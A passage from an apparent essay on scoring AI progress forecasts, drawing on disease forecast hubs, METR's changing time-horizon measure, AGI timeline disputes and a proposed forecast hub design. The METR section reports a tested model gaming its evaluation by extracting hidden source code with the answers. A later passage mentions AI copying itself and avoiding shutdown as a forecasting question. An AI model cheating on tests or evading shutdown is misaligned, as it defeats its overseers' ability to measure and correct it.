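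Flu hubs score forecasts across many weeks of a season. An epidemic rises, peaks and falls over a winter, so a team that always expects growth will be right in some weeks and wrong in others. An annual AI survey gives an optimist only one outcome for the year. Stability is another reason to trust flu rankings. Ten models kept nearly the same order over two seasons, with a rank correlation of 0.83, which would be unlikely if a season contained too little information to rank them. No AI contest has yet published a comparable figure from a large group that answered similar questions twice.

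### Costa's audit of the public record

Pooling several years of AI questions would raise the numbers, but only if the outcomes measured the same thing each time. Costa audited the public record up to 12 August 2026. The sample had 62 AI systems, of which 27 were closed, meaning that only the developer has the model itself, and 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. Costa wanted to relate each system's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, to its METR time horizon. Costa's counts imply this breakdown:

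| Public data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and METR horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 |
| METR horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both figures. The missing data are concentrated among the most recent closed models, since none of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample had a public compute estimate. Anyone who fills these gaps using older systems has to assume that developers still turn computing power into ability in the same way.

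This is a serious problem for people who build compute-based forecasts but a smaller one for a hub, which needs only the outcome to score a forecast. Forecasters can use whatever inputs are available.

The concentration of sources is a bigger problem for scoring. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. A fault in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52 measurements at once.

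The 73% may overstate METR's share of the record. Costa chose systems partly because they had the data for the intended analysis, which favours models that METR had tested. Also, 26 systems had METR horizons at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for all 52 METR measurements. Counting each tested system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still a majority.

### What happened to METR's time horizon

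METR's measure is probably the best candidate for a regular AI forecasting target because it has a published method and a long series of results, but it has changed repeatedly.

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its tests with version 1.1. METR (2026) reports that the number of tasks grew from 170 to 228. The staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or the estimated human time of another 53. They re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the old version. These are the results for some models that have both, in minutes at 50% success:

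| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Although the models hadn't changed, the horizon grew 16-fold from GPT-4 1106 to GPT-5 on the old version and 59-fold on the new one. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 with the new version.

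METR points out that most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals and that the doubling time since 2019 is still about 196 days, but that figure uses the old estimates for the three earliest models because METR had no new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new version is better overall. That may well be right, but even an improved test can make a forecast about the old version hard to score fairly.

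Costa estimates that the new results rise about 1.2 times as steeply as the old, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The estimate is based on the seven models that have both results, and leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28. Seven models are enough to detect a change in slope of about 25%, but detecting a 10% change would take about 31. The true slope may be steeper than estimated, because the calculation treats the old measurements as exact, and ignoring their errors usually makes the fitted line flatter.

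Linking two tests can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. On a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98, so the new test looked like the old one shifted by a constant amount. The slope was 1.31 on plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Whether models improved faster on the new test therefore depends partly on which scale the analyst chooses.

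Even within one version, the measured outcome is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers about nine months of progress. The median forecasts of LEAP's three groups for METR's 80% horizon differed far less, ranging from 3 to 3.5 hours. Organisers can still score forecasts against METR's central estimate, but much of the difference in score between similar forecasts will come from measurement error, and they will need more questions to average it out.

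Strong models have since made the measurement harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were solving almost everything in it. With few hard tasks left, choices in the analysis mattered more. METR's post on its modelling assumptions (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The same page says that METR may skip some models, so the record may leave out the best model.

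The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
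| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. A question tied to METR's usual rule would have a definite answer, 11.3 hours, but a forecaster could outscore others on it by predicting how much the next model will cheat. METR says that none of the three estimates is a robust measure of what the model can do.

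METR updated its measure again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, AI models designed new tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but judges might disagree, which is less of a problem when a program checks the answer. LEAP's question about the longest horizon in 2026 closes six weeks after this update, so its answer may depend on which version of the measure its rules specify.

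Some critics doubt that each doubling of the time horizon means the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the fast early growth was relying on a range in which the horizon was unusually easy to lengthen.

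Others question how well the horizon reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam converted scores on a general benchmark index into these METR-style horizons, so they aren't direct METR measurements. The companies' tasks are also messier than METR's. The gap is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a measure of all research work, but forecasts of that horizon can still be scored.

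### Other measures that moved

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 11 questions, and several of their measures changed or turned out to be inconsistent. The question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion could not be scored, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Losing one of so few questions matters, and it could also bias the record, because OpenAI controlled both the rating and whether there would be an outcome to score.

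Four of the five benchmarks had problems too:

| Benchmark | What changed or differed |
|---|---|
| OSWorld | an update in July 2025 altered most tasks, and about 10% of tasks used live data from the web |
| FrontierMath | the starting score came from OpenAI's own test, the final one from Epoch AI's |
| RE-Bench | the final score covered five of the seven tasks, and some leading models had no score |
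| SWE-bench Verified | the starting score shown to forecasters rose from 55% to 71.7% while the survey was open |

The OSWorld result also changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so its error doubled from 6.3 points to 12.6. Such a correction could reverse the ranking of two forecasters on that question. Someone who had predicted 66% would have gone from almost exactly right to 6.6 points too low, while someone who had predicted 72% would have gone from 5.7 points too high to almost exactly right.

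Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. The survey's forecasters had expected a score seven points above the 2025 result. In its analysis of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%, since separate studies put the error rate at 5% to 10% and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. Still, the faults make it harder to tell how much of the forecast error came from misjudging AI progress and how much from the test.

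Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. At that rate, an annual survey would get about two informative results from each benchmark. A monthly survey would produce more results, but they would all come from the same short rise in scores.

### How disease hubs coped with changing data

Health data also change after they are first reported. States reported COVID-19 cases late and revised them, and the definition of a reported case varied between states and over time. To check whether this distorted their results, Lopez and colleagues first dropped every week in which the count as of 2 April 2022 differed from the original report. In a separate check, they ran three algorithms to detect implausible daily counts and dropped any week with a day flagged by at least two of them. This removed 686 of 27,489 combinations of place and week, along with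 the week after each. The main findings held in both checks.

Errors of this kind matter less in a large record. A few hundred wrong outcomes out of 27,489 barely change the rankings, whereas one wrong outcome out of ten can decide who ranks first. But a new version of an AI benchmark is more like the spread of home testing, which affected every week, so no such check can remove its effect.

The closest parallel to benchmark versions is in the SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub. Its organisers sort virus sequences by the classification in use on the day of the forecast. MacArthur and colleagues describe two further safeguards.

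One deals with incomplete data. On 19 February 2025, the latest figures outside California seemed to show one variant jumping from under 25% to 50% of sequences in a week. Once the remaining sequences arrived, the rise was much more gradual. A team might score better by copying the early figure than by giving its real estimate, so the hub scores only days for which no sequences had been reported when the forecast was made. This excluded only 9.8% of the possible days.

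The hub's scoring also accounts for small samples. Over the first season, California supplied 9,220 sequences, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each. If a state has only one sequence, a variant's observed share is either 0% or 100%, whatever its true share. The hub takes a team's estimated shares, simulates drawing the number of sequences the state reported, and compares the simulated counts with the real ones, so teams don't have to guess how many samples a laboratory will process. A similar method could allow for the small number of long tasks in METR's tests.

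Using the old classification works because a computer can sort any new sequence by last year's rules. An AI hub could likewise run each new model on the version of the benchmark that was current when people made their forecasts. But once the best models solve nearly every task in that version, their scores are too close to tell them apart. Old virus classifications don't have this problem, which is the main reason the disease hubs' solution only partly carries over to AI.

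When FluSight changed its target from outpatient illness to hospital admissions, teams started a new record. Outcomes stayed comparable within each period, but the old record became a poorer guide to which models would forecast well, since statistical models lost their earlier advantage. FluSight could build a new record quickly because a single winter produces so many outcomes. An AI hub that had to replace its benchmarks every two years would start again just as its record was becoming useful.

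### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful missing number is ρ, the correlation between forecasters' score differences on different questions. AI Digest and the Forecasting Research Institute could estimate it roughly from the individual answers they already have. If ρ is about 0.05, an annual survey of 20 questions provides about as much information as ten independent questions, and a few years of results could reveal large differences in skill. If it is about 0.3, adding similar questions provides almost no further information.

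A more direct test is whether the same people do well twice. Suppose forecasters' true average scores have a spread of a quarter of the question-to-question standard deviation, and a round is worth m independent questions. The expected correlation between their scores in two such rounds is then

0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1/m)

This is 0.16 if m is 3, 0.38 if m is 10 and 0.86 if m is 100. FluSight's 0.83 is close to the value for m = 100, though flu teams may also differ more in skill than this example assumes. Early in 2027, AI Digest should be able to make this comparison for people who entered both its 2025 and 2026 surveys. A correlation near 0.8 would be strong evidence that ten or so AI questions contain more information than these calculations suggest, unless the same optimism happened to be right in both years.

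A second organisation could settle whether METR's measure is stable by testing similar abilities on the same models with its own tasks. If its results rose in step with METR's through a change of version, forecasters could treat both as measures of the same abilities. If the results diverged, a forecast of METR's horizon would mainly be a forecast of performance on METR's tests. The seven models that link versions 1.0 and 1.1 are too few to settle this, and METR tested all of them.

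## Whether short-run accuracy carries over to AGI timelines

Nobody has shown that people who forecast next year's AI results well also have better AGI timelines. Researchers have compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs in two exercises and found no link in either. Both exercises could easily have missed a modest link, so the question is still mostly open. For now, a more promising approach is to ask forecasters what they expect to see on the way to AGI and when, and to score their answers.

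### From a good score to a credible date

Someone who trusts a timeline because of the forecaster's past scores is relying on an argument with three steps:

1. The forecaster scored well on next year's benchmarks, so they understand what drives AI progress.
2. They understand what drives progress now, so they can predict it ten or twenty years ahead.
3. They can predict benchmarks that far ahead, so they know when AI will be able to do most human work.

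The first step fails if the score came from luck or from extending a trend line. Two people can also give the same forecast for opposite reasons. In LEAP's survey on AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some participants attributed the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without extra hiring. Both groups could score equally well on data-centre construction in 2026 and still give very different forecasts for 2035.

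The second step fails if something that hardly matters within a year matters a lot within fifteen. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Someone forecasting next year's scores can often ignore that, but someone predicting AGI in the 2040s needs a view on what happens after the text runs out. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which 38–39% of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead. That is evidence that long-range forecasting is harder, but not that the people who are good at it differ from those who are good at short-range forecasting.

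A ranking of forecasters can reverse between short and long horizons. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 language models as forecasters in a simulated world, on quantities such as population and territory. At the shortest horizon, models with higher general capability tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At the longest, they tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). Human forecasters may not behave like language models, so this shows only that a reversal is possible.

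The third step is about what benchmarks mean, and people with very different timelines often disagree about exactly that.

### Two direct tests

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was held partly to find out whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

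This is an indirect test of AGI timelines, because someone can expect AGI soon and still think extinction very unlikely. Many of the 38 questions were also about subjects other than AI, such as the price of hydrogen, and accuracy on those is little reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI.

The AI Digest survey comes closer, because it asked the same people about benchmarks and about the date of human-level AI. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, even though Epoch AI found that the 2030 group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Forecasting above the median would have improved accuracy on Cybench and OSWorld but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified, so neither group gained much overall.

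There is a good case that these tests couldn't have detected a link between short-run skill and accuracy on long-run questions, though the results could also mean that short-run skill is irrelevant to those questions.

In the AI Digest survey, half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the "later" group still expected it in the 2030s. The survey therefore mostly compared people whose timelines differed by a few years, and it provides almost no evidence about people who expect AGI in 2060.

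The main problem in the tournament was noise. A score based on few questions measures accuracy poorly, which shrinks the correlation that researchers can observe between accuracy and long-run beliefs. On average, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the correlation expected between two rounds of scores. Under the earlier assumptions about how much forecasters differ in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19 if the 38 questions carried as much information as ten independent ones, and as 0.12 if they carried as much as three. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 would have failed to reach significance about a third of the time in the first case and two thirds of the time in the second.

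A true correlation of 0.5 would probably have shown up in either case, so the result is some evidence against a strong link. (The calculation treats participants as independent, which they weren't, since they all forecast the same outcomes.)

A different kind of accuracy did go with long-run beliefs. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports how this related to their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100:

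| Skill at predicting other participants | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Worst fifth | 7% | 32% |

One explanation is that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments concluded that the risk of extinction was low. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so if most participants gave low estimates, anyone who gave a very high one would probably be bad at predicting the others' estimates, whether or not their own was right.

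### Same benchmarks, different decades

To illustrate disagreement about what benchmarks mean, Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark gains measure progress towards human-level AI. Two people who differ in this way will get the same score if they give the same benchmark forecasts.

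METR's time horizon can illustrate how large this kind of disagreement has to be to move an AGI date by about three years. Suppose two people both expect the 80% horizon to keep doubling every seven months from the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May 2026. The first thinks AGI will arrive when the horizon reaches a working month, about 167 hours. That takes 5.75 doublings, which gives a date of about September 2029. The second thinks METR's tasks are much tidier than real work and that AGI requires a horizon 40 times longer, roughly the gap Naam estimated between METR-style horizons and AI companies' internal ones. This adds 5.3 doublings and moves the date to late 2032.

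So if the trend holds, a fortyfold disagreement about what the benchmark means moves the forecast date by only about three years. For the two forecasts to differ by decades, the second person has to believe something stronger, such as that the trend will slow sharply or that some essential part of human work doesn't appear in such tests at all. A forecast hub can ask forecasters about both possibilities.

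People may also agree about AI's abilities but disagree about their effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to give a probability for each scenario. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about what a given level of AI would do, rather than how fast AI will improve. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5%. Scoring these experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks would therefore address the smaller part of their disagreement.

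Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that people call the arrival of AGI. First the capability exists, probably inside one company. Then organisations adopt it widely, and finally it changes the economy and society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster.

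The widest gap is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which describes a project that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

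### Breaking a timeline into dated claims

Argument has done little to close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the persuasion tournament had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, yet neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. Outcomes might do more to close them. Anyone with a date for AGI must also have some idea of what will happen before it, and those earlier events can be written down and scored.

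Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that would undermine long timelines. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. Here is an invented chain that uses both, for one forecaster who expects AGI around 2031 and another who expects it around 2055. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims came true:

| Claim | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
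|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, AI completes 80% of software projects that take a person two weeks | 90% | 80% |
| By the end of 2028, outside auditors find that AI does over half the research at leading AI companies | 80% | 40% |
| By the end of 2030, AI outperforms most professionals, at similar cost, in half of a random sample of office jobs | 70% | 10% |

Suppose a reader starts by giving the two forecasters equal weight. After each outcome, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two gave to what happened. If the first claim comes true, the ratio is 90/80, and the early forecaster's weight rises only from 50% to 53%. This claim is the most like a benchmark question, and it hardly helps because the two nearly agree on it. If the second comes true as well, the weight rises to 69%. The third then matters most:

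| What happens | Weight on the early forecaster |
|---|---|
| First claim fails | 33% |
| First comes true, second fails | 27% |
| First two come true, third fails | 43% |
| All three come true | 94% |

The log score can be used in the same way. If all three claims come true, the forecasters' total penalties are 0.69 and 3.44, and the difference of about 2.76 corresponds to odds of nearly 16 to 1. A hub that publishes log scores for such claims would let readers track each view's credibility as the outcomes come in. But the scores compare only these two views, and both may be wrong.

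One miss shouldn't discredit a forecaster. The early forecaster, for example, gave the third claim a 30% chance of failing. But if three independent claims each have an 80% chance of coming true, all three will fail only 1 time in 125, so a forecaster who gave those odds and missed all three probably has a bad model.

Intermediate claims with set dates also make it harder for forecasters to keep postponing AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. Someone who does this never reaches the predicted date for AGI, but if they had also made intermediate claims, they would have to explain a growing number of failures.

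Claims that separate the views are hard to find. The worried and sceptical groups in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair of participants, the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes.

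If each of ten questions closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40%. This assumes the answers are independent, but the researchers don't know how correlated they are. The two groups' top questions also differed, with the worried group's tending to be about alignment research and the sceptics' more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes benchmark forecasts will settle arguments about catastrophe, but less so for timelines, because those groups already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would follow. Capability questions should better distinguish between people who disagree about when AI will reach a given level, although nobody has yet run the same exercise on AGI dates.

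Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, as does the next batch from the persuasion tournament. Researchers can then check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, which is the closest thing to a real test of the second step. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

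### Deciding when AGI has arrived

The last claim in any such chain is that AGI exists, which requires a definition and someone to judge whether AI has met it. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Naming a single judge makes the rule simple, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress.

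LEAP leaves the decision to its own panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its AGI question asks whether more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that a commercially available AI system meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
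- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 estimate does not account for the 20% chance that the panel never agrees in time. Including that chance, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the medians for separate questions need not come from the same people. The institute also summarizes the definition inconsistently. In a footnote, it requires the system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

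Published timelines disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues report a Metaculus median of about 2033 in early 2026 and point out that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions. A platform needs conditions that somebody can check, and these are usually narrower and easier to meet than the general idea of AGI. Wording changes the answers even within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of the 2047 and 2116 medians mentioned earlier, treats these wording effects as evidence against its respondents' accuracy.

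But differences in definition can't fully explain why the forecast dates differ. AI Digest asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical tasks. That standard is harder to meet than LEAP's in most respects, yet the median date was 2030, two decades earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. The difference must come mainly from who answered.

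Resolution by panel has its own problems. As with LEAP's question about rapid progress by 2030, an answer depends partly on what someone believes about the panel. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works out how much this can matter. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. Their forecast that the panel will say "rapid" should be

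0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

That is 13 points above their own probability of rapid progress. Similarly, someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks experts will argue for a decade about whether it has arrived should give a date of about 2045, the same as someone who expects AGI in 2045 and immediate agreement.

The panel may also not last long enough to vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year survey, while the AGI question runs to 2100. Any later panel would have different members, and forecasters in 2026 would have to guess who they will be. If the same people stay on, they will be judging a question they have forecast themselves, and may be tempted to vote for the answer that makes them look right.

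Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defends questions of this kind by arguing that they can be scored and that researchers can trust a panel more than any one member. Even a stubborn panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can usefully predict what everyone else will say. That is a fair defence of asking the question, and a panel depends less on one person's opinion than the Bostrom rule does. But his argument doesn't justify reading the answer as an AGI timeline. To get a timeline, LEAP would also have to ask panelists when they think AI will meet the definition, and how long after that they expect most of the panel to agree that it has.

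## What an informative AI forecast hub would require

A hub for AI progress could avoid most disputes over how to resolve its questions by asking for forecasts of numbers that somebody already publishes regularly, as FluSight does with hospital admissions. It could also reuse much of the disease hubs' infrastructure. It would need to differ from them mainly because AI has far fewer numbers to forecast, and the tests that produce many of those numbers keep changing.

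### Rounds and targets

Quarterly rounds would suit most AI targets, with forecasts for 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The three-month forecasts would produce scores in the first year, while the 24-month ones would leave time for new investment and training methods to affect the results. But long forecasts would overlap, so a single surprise could make a team's 24-month forecasts miss in eight consecutive rounds, which would provide little more evidence than one miss.

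Monthly rounds would add less than their frequency suggests. METR added new models to its time-horizon page in only eight of the 11 months from July 2025 to May 2026, and not every new model set a record. People also tire of frequent rounds, as happened in the UK's COVID-19 contest. Monthly rounds make more sense for questions about prices, which change often, and for forecasts made by computer programs, where fatigue isn't a problem.

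A dozen targets, three from each of these groups, would be a manageable start:

| Group | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | the longest METR 80% time horizon | the test may become too easy |
| Cost | the lowest price at which any public model reaches a set score | someone has to test cheap models too |
| Use | the share of firms that report using AI in a government survey | answers depend on the wording |
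| Revenue | an AI company's quarterly revenue | prices and marketing matter as well as ability |

Revenue forecasts have become easier to settle because Anthropic completed its stock-market listing in November 2026 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026), and listed companies have to publish accounts.

Spreading the targets makes forecasters' errors less correlated, but it doesn't remove the shortage of evidence. Twelve targets and four rounds a year give 48 outcomes. Suppose the differences between two forecasters' scores have the same correlation across all the targets in a quarter, and each quarter is independent of the last:

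| Correlation within a quarter | Independent outcomes a year | Years to detect a large difference in skill | Years to detect a moderate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 2.8 | 11 |

Here a large difference is half a standard deviation, such as the gap between a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each coin flip and one who claims certainty about the result. A moderate difference is a quarter of a standard deviation. Real calendar quarters aren't independent, so these times are optimistic.

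The organisers should choose benchmarks by a published rule, so that nobody can pick the ones that favour a particular forecaster or company. The Variant Nowcast Hub picks its variants this way. MacArthur and colleagues also decided not to ask for forecasts of variants that didn't exist yet, because new variants emerge too randomly. An AI hub should likewise leave out tests that nobody has written yet.

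### Freezing a test, and replacing it

For each benchmark, the organisers would fix the tasks, the software that runs the model, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how cheating is handled. They would keep that version running until every forecast made under it had resolved.

A hub that used METR's time horizon would also have to freeze the estimates of how long tasks take people. METR usually bases these estimates on people who finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the time estimates as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

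A hub might therefore ask about growth instead, such as how many times longer the best model's time horizon will be than a reference model's on the same tasks. An error that changed both horizons by the same factor would cancel out. The ratio would be harder to explain to the public, though, and would still depend on which tasks METR chose.

The organisers have to set the rule for replacing a test before they need it. They could stop opening questions on a version of the test once the best model solves 80% of its tasks, then run the old and new versions side by side for a year. This would take a lot of work, as METR makes about 1,000 runs to test one model, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

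Some tests would still stop being useful before their 24-month questions resolved. The organisers could set a ceiling for those questions and count every higher forecast or result as equal to it. The score would remain proper, but it would no longer distinguish forecasters who expected AI to pass the ceiling narrowly from those who expected it to go far beyond.

### What forecasters submit and how they are compared

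LEAP collects three percentiles, while the COVID-19 hub collected 23 quantiles. Three are too few to show how likely a forecaster thinks extreme jumps are, and 23 are a lot to ask of a person. Seven would be a fair compromise: the median and the ends of the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals.

The hub would enter two baselines in every round, "no change" and "the trend continues". The trend baseline needs a formula fixed in advance, including the period of past data it uses, so that the organisers can't later make it easier or harder to beat. The official forecast would be the unweighted median of the submitted forecasts at each quantile, even though a weighted ensemble would beat it in some years.

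A hub needs a rule for missed rounds because forecasters may skip the quarters they find hardest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes an adjustment for question difficulty that lets ForecastBench compare forecasters who have no questions in common. The ranking therefore depends heavily on that adjustment. A new hub would be safer using relative WIS and ranking only teams that had made at least half of the possible forecasts. Good newcomers would have to wait for a rank, but the hub could publish their scores in the meantime.

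The hub should also report scores separately for smooth and abrupt periods, since a forecaster who only extends trends will look good until a trend breaks. A quarter could count as abrupt for a target if the result fell outside the trend baseline's 80% interval. If the baseline is well calibrated, that will happen about three times in four years for each target, so the separate scores will be noisy. They are also subject to the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring only the abrupt quarters favors forecasters who always predict jumps, so prizes should depend on all quarters. The hub could also ask for the probability of a jump in every round.

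### One target in full

A hub might specify the longest METR 80% time horizon as a forecast target. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a task takes people, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Deadline for forecasts | 31 March 2027 |
| Dates to forecast | 30 June 2027, 30 September 2027, 31 March 2028 and 31 March 2029 |
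| Quantity | the longest 80% time horizon, in hours, of any model released by that date |
| Preview models | count if METR lists them |
| Version | the tasks, human times and analysis code that METR uses on the deadline |
| Cheating | counts as failure |
| Resolution | METR's central estimate as it stands 90 days after the date; later corrections don't count |
| Ceiling | the longest horizon that METR considers reliable for that version on the deadline |
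| Missing data | the question is void if METR has tested no model released since the deadline |
| Forecast | seven quantiles, in hours |
| Score | WIS on base-2 logarithms |

The 90-day wait allows for METR's delays, but METR also skips some models. When it updated its page in May 2026, it listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Without the missing-data rule, a forecast of "no change" could win just because METR hadn't published results for new models.

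With base-2 logarithms, one unit of error is one doubling. Suppose the longest horizon is 4 hours on the deadline and 16 hours a year later. The two forecasters in this example are invented, and the trend baseline assumes a doubling every seven months:

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4–4 | 4–4 | 4–4 | 2.00 |
| Trend | 13.1 | 9.3–18.6 | 6.6–26.3 | 4.6–37.1 | 0.19 |
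| Cautious forecaster | 11.3 | 8–16 | 5.7–22.6 | 4–32 | 0.22 |
| Bold forecaster | 32 | 26.9–38.1 | 22.6–45.3 | 19.0–53.8 | 0.65 |

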